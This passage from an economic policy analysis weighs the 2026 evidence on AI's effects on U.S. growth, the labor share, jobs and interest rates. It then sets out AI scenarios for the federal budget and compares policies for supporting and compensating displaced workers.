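| GDP growth, third quarter: 4.3% annual rate | Faster than the substantial case in 2027 |
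| GDP growth, four quarters: about 2.2% | The modest case in 2027 |
| Output per hour, past year: 2.4% | The trend since 2019 |
| Labor share: down about 1 point since the first quarter | A faster fall than in the extreme case |
| Unemployment: 4.0%, slightly lower than in August | No effect from AI |

The labor share is the most misleading of these indicators. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that it fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter, although later revisions may account for part of the drop. In the extreme scenario, it falls only about 0.6 points in the second half of 2026. AI was doing too little work to cause a full-point drop in half a year.

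The labor share was also falling long before generative AI. According to a November speech by Barr, summarized in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), it stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001. The decline has averaged roughly 0.3 percentage points a year, so over a year and a half the old trend alone would produce more than half of the fall expected in the substantial case. Economists disagree about the causes. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income.

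The record low also reveals a weakness in the definition of a transformative path. If any labor share below the postwar range counts, the United States is already on a transformative path, even though AI does less than 2 percent of the work. The speed and cause of a fall in the labor share matter more than its level.

### Jobs in exposed occupations

National employment figures combine AI's effects with everything else that happens to the economy, but studies of particular groups can compare workers whose jobs AI affects with those whose jobs it doesn't.

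The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Barr describes a study of records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment fell for people starting their careers in highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to beginners in less exposed fields and experienced workers in the same occupations. Other researchers reached similar conclusions from résumés and job postings.

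Comparing beginners with experienced colleagues removes the effect of any shock that hits a whole occupation equally, but not the effect of shocks that mainly affect hiring, because beginners suffer most when companies stop hiring for any reason. Software companies, for example, hired heavily in 2021 and later cut back. The similar pattern in customer service makes it less likely that the technology industry's troubles explain the whole pattern.

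Research on all workers finds much smaller effects. One paper that Barr cites concludes that AI replaces labor on individual tasks but has little effect on total employment, because workers move to other tasks and companies expand elsewhere. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared workers' use of chatbots with their employment records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. In a New York Fed survey, some companies using AI reported reduced hiring plans and a few layoffs, but many more planned to retrain their staff.

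Government officials also saw little damage by mid-2026. In May, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026) found no conclusive evidence that job losses from AI exceeded job gains. New claims for unemployment insurance were low and stable. In a 2025 Fed survey, the vast majority of small businesses said AI had not changed their labor costs.

These findings don't contradict the evidence on young workers. Suppose beginners hold 5 percent of cognitive jobs and AI reduces their employment by 10 percent. Total cognitive employment would fall by half a percent, which would be hard to detect in national data.

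According to the model's formulas, by mid-2026 AI had reduced demand for cognitive workers by 0.3 percent in the modest case, 0.5 percent in the substantial case and 0.8 percent in the extreme case. A study that finds no overall effect is therefore consistent with all three. The evidence would become more useful if the losses spread to experienced workers or grew as AI improved.

There is less evidence on pay. In February, Barr saw little sign that AI had affected wage growth or income distribution, and Korinek and colleagues describe the research on starting wages in AI-exposed occupations as mixed.

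### What financial markets expect

Investors have a reason to think about 2030 now, so a boom could show up in market prices before it appears in the statistics. Faster expected growth makes people less willing to save, so it should raise long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation). Each additional percentage point of expected average yearly growth over ten years raises the ten-year real rate by η points, according to the formula that links growth to the return on capital.

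Suppose that η is 2, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, that consumption grows in line with GDP, and that growth returns to 2 percent in 2030. If investors were certain of the modest case, the ten-year real rate would be about 0.2 percentage points higher than without AI. It would be 1.4 points higher in the substantial case and more than 5 points higher in the extreme one.

Investors aren't certain which case will happen, and a small chance of a boom raises the rate only slightly. If they gave the extreme case a 10 percent chance and otherwise expected no effect from AI, the rate would rise about 0.4 points. Changes in government borrowing or inflation risk can easily move it that much. Market rates can therefore show that investors don't think the extreme case is likely, but not whether they give it a 10 percent chance or none.

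The best-known test compares bond yields before and after the release of major AI models. In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields usually fell, including those on inflation-protected bonds, whereas higher growth expectations should raise them. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts because a model disappointed them, or they may have become less worried about a catastrophe, which would also lower yields by making saving more attractive. The study also had few releases to examine.

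Interest rates were rising in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than AI. In early December, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate by a quarter point, to a range of 4.00 to 4.25 percent, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026). Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent over the previous year, so a large part of that rate only compensates lenders for inflation.

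AI contributes to the rise in interest rates even if it never makes the economy more productive. Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson said in November that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Companies that borrow for data centers also compete with other borrowers for savings. Both pressures raise rates during construction. To estimate growth expectations from the bond market, an analyst would have to use long-term inflation-protected yields and subtract the effect of this borrowing, which nobody can measure precisely.

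Displacement can also push interest rates down, because workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save more, even if the economy is about to boom. Scenarios with both fast growth and severe disruption therefore don't clearly predict where rates will go.

### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues describe McKinsey's 2023 forecast as comparable, as well as one by Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson. All three forecasts roughly match the substantial case.

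If the extra growth had begun in mid-2023, output per hour would now be about 5 percent higher than without AI. No such jump is visible. Productivity growth over the past year was 0.9 percentage points faster than the 2007 to 2019 trend, a little over half the increase Goldman predicted. But the acceleration since 2019 was nearly as large, and it began too early for generative AI to have caused it. Growth over the past year was also only 0.2 points faster than the average since 1947.

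The forecasts haven't failed, though, because Goldman's figure applied to the ten years after adoption became widespread. About a fifth of firms used AI in 2026, so the ten years have arguably not begun. This makes the forecast hard to test, because as long as productivity disappoints, its defenders can say that adoption is not yet wide enough. The forecast would have been more useful if it had given a date for each level of adoption.

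The data don't confirm the skeptics' forecasts either. Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year is too small to detect in productivity figures that the government regularly revises by more than that. So far, the data are evidence against a large boost by 2026, but they are little help in judging which forecaster will be right by 2033.

### False signals

A recession could look like displacement by AI. Fed chair Kevin Warsh warned in November that disappointing returns on AI investment could pull down share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Many office workers might then lose their jobs because AI had earned too little, not because it had replaced them. Output growth should help distinguish the two, because unemployment rises in both but growth speeds up in the extreme case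 and slows in Warsh's example.

Productivity is a poor way to tell a downturn from an AI boom, because it can rise when companies cut staff faster than output. Recoveries also distort it. Before the third quarter of 2026, productivity last grew by at least 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns.

Lower immigration can hide job losses. The labor force shrank by 1 million people over the past year, according to Rainey. If all of them had stayed and were looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent, the same as in the substantial case in 2030, instead of 4.0 percent. That is an upper limit, because many of them retired or left the country and would not otherwise have been unemployed.

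A shrinking labor force also lowers the GDP growth to expect without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the labor force grows 0.33 percent a year, but over the past year it fell by about 0.6 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, that difference lowers GDP growth by roughly half a point. Growth of 2.2 percent would then be 0.7 points above the no-AI path instead of 0.2, and an analyst who kept the old path would miss most of the extra growth, whatever its cause.

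It is hard to tell whether employers have stopped hiring because they need fewer people or because they can't find any. The economist Carl Weinberg took the November figures as a sign of full employment, since most people who want jobs have them. But average hourly wages rose only 3 percent in a year, more slowly than prices. A shortage of workers should have pushed them up faster.

Data-center construction can produce several of the effects expected from AI itself. It adds to GDP while it lasts, as the 2025 figures showed, and it raises pay outside office work. Cook reported in May that wages in specialty construction trades had picked up notably, and companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans, most of them not yet built. Builders' pay also rises in the model, but electricians wiring a data center can get the same raise before its computers are in use. Pay in jobs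 not tied to the construction boom, such as nursing aide and cook, would be a clearer test of AI's own effect.

Measured productivity growth also depends on the sector. Over the past year, output per hour rose 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing. Because an analyst could cite the first figure as evidence of a boom or the second as evidence of stagnation, they should choose the measure before the data arrive and keep using it.

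Revisions can be larger than the effect an analyst is trying to find. The government first put third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4 percent and raised it to 4.3 percent a month later. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, and the bureau's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised that to 2.2 percent.

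Using a full year of data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The latest revision raised productivity growth over the past year from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. That 0.3-point change is more than AI adds to growth in 2027 in the modest case. In the substantial case, AI adds 1.3 points that year, so revisions of the same size would make the effect harder to measure but wouldn't hide it.

The longest delay is between adopting a technology and measuring its gains. Barr cites evidence from manufacturing that productivity follows a J-shaped curve after companies adopt new technology. It falls at first, while they retrain workers and redesign operations, and rises later for those that persist. Weak productivity in 2027 could therefore mean either that AI saves little or that companies are still reorganizing. Checking whether companies are in fact reorganizing would help to distinguish the two. In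 May, Cook found that many businesses using AI had not yet changed how they organized work. If that remained true in 2028, the J-curve would do little to explain weak productivity, because the reorganization that causes the initial fall would hardly have begun.

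## Using the scenarios to plan budgets and support for workers

Scenarios help a planner only if they call for different decisions. Dynan and colleagues estimate how four scenarios would affect the federal budget and ask what Congress might do in each. The table shortens their names for the scenarios. Its debt figures are calculated by subtracting their estimates from CBO's projection that debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 30 years.

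| Case | Extra TFP growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | none | none | | 175% of GDP |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | none | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

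Debt is about 101 percent of GDP today, so AI slows its rise in all four cases but doesn't stop it.

### Why faster growth lowers the debt

In the shared-gains case, GDP is 16 percent higher after 30 years, and debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP. The reduction has three parts, in percentage points of GDP:

30 (slower spending) + 2 (more revenue) + 7 (existing debt, after higher interest) = 39

Higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, but this adds little revenue, only 0.14 percent of GDP even in the thirtieth year. The government's existing debt shrinks relative to a larger economy, though higher interest rates offset part of that benefit.

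Most of the improvement comes from programs that grow more slowly than the economy. Social Security bases a new retiree's pension on wages, so starting pensions rise with productivity, but after that they rise only with prices. As incomes grow, fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. For Medicare, which covers older people, CBO holds spending fixed for the first ten years however fast the economy grows. Spending on defense, research, transportation and other programs that Congress funds each year grows with inflation for a decade and then with GDP. Its share of GDP falls from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056, although much of that fall would happen without AI.

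Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let retirees fall behind workers and public services shrink relative to everything else people buy. In the past, Congress has kept revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programs roughly stable as a share of GDP. If it did the same for all spending except interest, the 30-point reduction in debt would disappear, and debt would reach 166 percent of GDP instead of 136. Debt would probably end up between these two figures, because Congress would have to change the Social Security formula to make pensions keep up with wages.

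The estimate also depends on interest rates, which CBO expects to rise by about as much as TFP growth. If they didn't rise at all, debt would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP. But if people's preference for steady consumption (η) is 2, the formula that links growth to the return on capital implies a rise about twice as large as CBO's. That could shrink the 39-point improvement to around 27 points.

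### How unequal gains change the budget

If all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households, the budget improves further, because these households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. By the thirtieth year the extra income is about 14 percent of GDP, so the higher rate brings in another 0.7 percent of GDP a year. Debt ends up lower by 49 percent of GDP instead of 39, although more people still qualify for Medicaid. A government that looked only at its debt would prefer this case, even though four fifths of the population gain nothing.

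The main question for Congress then becomes how much to redistribute. It could expand benefits for low-income people, such as housing assistance and health insurance subsidies. It could also offer cheap or free services to everyone, such as preschool or care for older people, which might win wider support from voters.

In the job-losses case, unemployment rises by one percentage point over a decade and labor-force participation falls by the same amount. About 3 million people are affected at any time, compared with 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. Dynan and colleagues didn't estimate the debt separately for this case. They assume that other workers make up the lost output, perhaps by working longer hours, so GDP and debt are the same as in the unequal-gains case. Debt would be higher than 126 percent if nobody made up the lost output, so that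 figure is not evidence that layoffs would cost the government nothing.

In the capital-wins case, TFP growth rises twice as much, but debt falls no further because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of about 10 percent on ordinary returns from new investment and 28 percent on existing assets and unusually high profits. Averaging the two gives 19 percent, which they lower to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. The tax rate on capital affects the debt almost as much as AI does in this case. If workers in the richest fifth shared the extra income, the government would tax it at 25.9 percent instead, and debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP, to about 81 percent of GDP, which is lower than today.

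### Support for people who lose jobs

Unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former pay, up to a limit, for 26 weeks. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends it over new programs because it already exists in all 50 states and responds to many kinds of shock. Officials also don't have to decide whether AI caused a layoff. But six months may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation, and the payments stop when the worker takes a new job, even if it pays much less than the old one.

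Wage insurance covers part of that drop in pay. Under a program for workers displaced by foreign trade, people aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The program has lapsed for anyone laid off after June 2022. One study, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that the insurance shortened unemployment by almost four months on average and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. A drawback is that two people doing the same job for the same pay would get different incomes because one used to earn more.

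The evidence on retraining is mixed. Dynan and colleagues find the best results in programs that screen applicants and prepare them for industries that are hiring locally. Participants in the trade program also earned more over the following decade, but the benefit faded, possibly because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the effects of six policies, each adopted on its own. These are the median economist's answers for 2030 if AI progress is rapid:

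| Policy | Effect on yearly GDP growth | Effect on labor-force participation | Economists in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.2 points | +1 point | 72% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| Large federal AI development program | +0.2 points | 0 | 56% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 points | 37% |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| Guaranteed public jobs | 0 | +2 points | 14% |

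An extra percentage point of participation is about 2.8 million people. That would offset all of the fall in participation in the job-losses case, and about half the difference between the economists' own forecast for 2030 and their forecast under rapid AI. The retraining policy was generous, with up to $25,000 a year for courses and paid time to study while still employed. Given the mixed record of past programs, the forecast gain looks optimistic. The economists gave the policy only a 10 percent chance of being adopted by the end of 2026.

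Economists' support for a policy doesn't depend much on these two effects. Guaranteed jobs would raise participation most but had the least support among them, while most economists favored better unemployment insurance despite expecting it to have neither effect. That is reasonable, because unemployment insurance exists to protect people's incomes. Guaranteed jobs were much more popular with the public, 57 percent of whom favored them.

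Retraining could matter more in the extreme case of the Anthropic Institute model. If retraining made switching occupations as easy as in normal times, a displaced office worker's maximum chance of finding a job each month would rise from 3 percent to 13 percent, but only if enough employers had openings.

### What full compensation would cost

In the extreme case, total pay in the cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI. These occupations would have earned 62.4 percent of all pay, and workers would have received 60 percent of income, so the loss as a share of GDP without AI is

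0.31 × 0.624 × 0.60 = 0.116

or 11.6 percent. Because GDP is 32.4 percent higher in this case, the loss is a little under 9 percent of actual GDP. Korinek and colleagues compare a transfer of this size to Social Security and Medicare combined, and note that no government has ever paid so much in response to a new technology.

They say the transfer would leave the rest of the economy "more than 20 percent ahead", but their results imply a larger gain. The 32.4 percent rise in GDP already takes the lost pay into account, so after the transfer everyone else would share the whole increase, which would raise their combined income by about half.

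A transfer of 9 percent of GDP would replace all the pay lost from cognitive occupations, including the pay of people who have found work in other occupations. Compensating only people who are unemployed or still in cognitive jobs would take about 6 percent of GDP.

This table repeats the calculation for the other cases, including the footnote scenario, which combines the substantial case's AI with the extreme case's disruption. The tax row applies Dynan and colleagues' 15 percent rate to the additional income from capital. Amounts are percentages of GDP without AI.

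| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Footnote scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 7.2 |
| Pay lost in cognitive occupations | 0.1 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Loss as a share of the gain | 7% | 21% | 36% | 84% |
| Federal tax on additional capital income | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Existing taxes on capital would raise enough to compensate cognitive workers in the modest case. They would cover about two thirds of the cost in the substantial case, two fifths in the extreme case and less than a third in the footnote scenario. The footnote scenario has a smaller GDP gain than the substantial case, but it is the hardest for a government to deal with. Full compensation would leave only 1.2 percent of GDP for everyone else, so the winners would have good reason to resist.

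### Ways to raise the money

Taxing capital more heavily is the most direct way to pay for large transfers. Congress could raise the corporate tax rate or end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited an asset. Either change would discourage some investment and push some capital abroad. Workers could bear part of the cost, because wages in the Anthropic Institute model fall when capital becomes scarcer. A consumption tax that exempts moderate spending would avoid some of this damage, since it could tax large AI profits when investors spend them.

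The government could also own shares in companies through a public investment fund. Companies have many ways to reduce their taxes, but they want to pay their shareholders, so the public might collect more as an owner than through taxes. Future politicians would also find it harder to give away shares than to cut a tax rate. But much of the wealth from AI may build up before companies go public. To get some of it, the fund would have to invest in private companies, which is riskier and harder to manage. If the government borrowed to buy the shares, it would also lose money if they earned less than the interest on its debt.

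A basic income would cost far more than compensating displaced workers. Paying each person $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, or about 17 percent of today's GDP, and most of the money would go to people who hadn't lost a job to AI. Many people want work as well as income. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 67 percent thought a world where robots did most jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity.

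### Policies that make sense in several cases

Waiting for clearer evidence would let Congress design policies for the problems that actually appear. But much of the debate about how to respond to Chinese competition began only after the damage was entrenched. In the capital-wins case, owners of capital might also gain enough political power to block higher taxes before the evidence is clear.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small programs now that Congress could expand later, such as a modernized trade program that also covers other displaced workers, and modest public purchases of shares. Help for displaced workers would be useful even if AI had little effect, since trade and other technologies will continue to eliminate jobs. The case for purchasing shares is weaker, because buying them exposes the government to losses in a stock market crash and mainly pays off if capital's share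 of income rises. Dynan and colleagues think the cost of acting early might be low but don't estimate it.

Congress could also write automatic triggers into law. Aid for workers might begin when unemployment stayed above a set level, and stock purchases when capital's share of income passed a set level. The scenarios show that these levels are hard to choose. A trigger at 5 percent unemployment would never go off in the substantial case, even though unemployment among cognitive workers rises by more than half. It could also miss people who stop looking for work. A trigger tied to a record high in capital's share might go off immediately, because the labor share is already at a record low. Unemployment among cognitive workers and the speed of the fall in the labor share would be better signals.

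Triggers also need timely data and agencies that can pay people quickly. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) puts better measurement first among its recommendations, because government statistics don't yet track AI's adoption or its effects on jobs well enough. Better measurement is one of the safest investments, since it costs little and is useful in every scenario.

### Planning for only one case

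A government that planned only for the substantial case would budget about 1.6 percent of GDP to compensate cognitive workers, far short of the nearly 9 percent needed in the extreme case or the 5.6 percent needed in the footnote scenario. Averaging the modest, substantial and extreme cases gives about 3.5 percent, which is too much for the first two and much too little for the third. A program that grows with the number of people who need it, as unemployment insurance does, works better than a fixed budget based on any one case.

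Public debate often makes a similar mistake by treating retraining and a basic income as alternatives, when a government can expand retraining now and also prepare a way to pay larger transfers if they become necessary. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes one camp that expects AI to be a normal technology and another that expects mass displacement. The two camps argue over which policy the country needs, as if it had to settle on one forecast first.

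### Using 30-year budget figures for 2030

The 39-point reduction in debt is an estimate for the 2050s, and very little of it would come by 2030. If the yearly savings on spending grow steadily from zero over 30 years, only (4/30)², or about 2 percent, of the total would have built up after four years. That is roughly half a percent of GDP. The larger economy would lower the debt ratio by up to another 1.5 points, before counting higher interest rates. The estimate therefore doesn't support a promise that AI will soon pay for tax cuts.

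The unemployment figures are also easy to misuse. In the capital-wins case, the unemployment rate rises by only 2 percentage points, compared with 8 in the extreme case. Dynan and colleagues spread the 2-point increase over three decades, which would make it about a quarter of a point by 2030. Because they assumed this gradual pace, the small increase doesn't show that sudden, widespread layoffs are unlikely.
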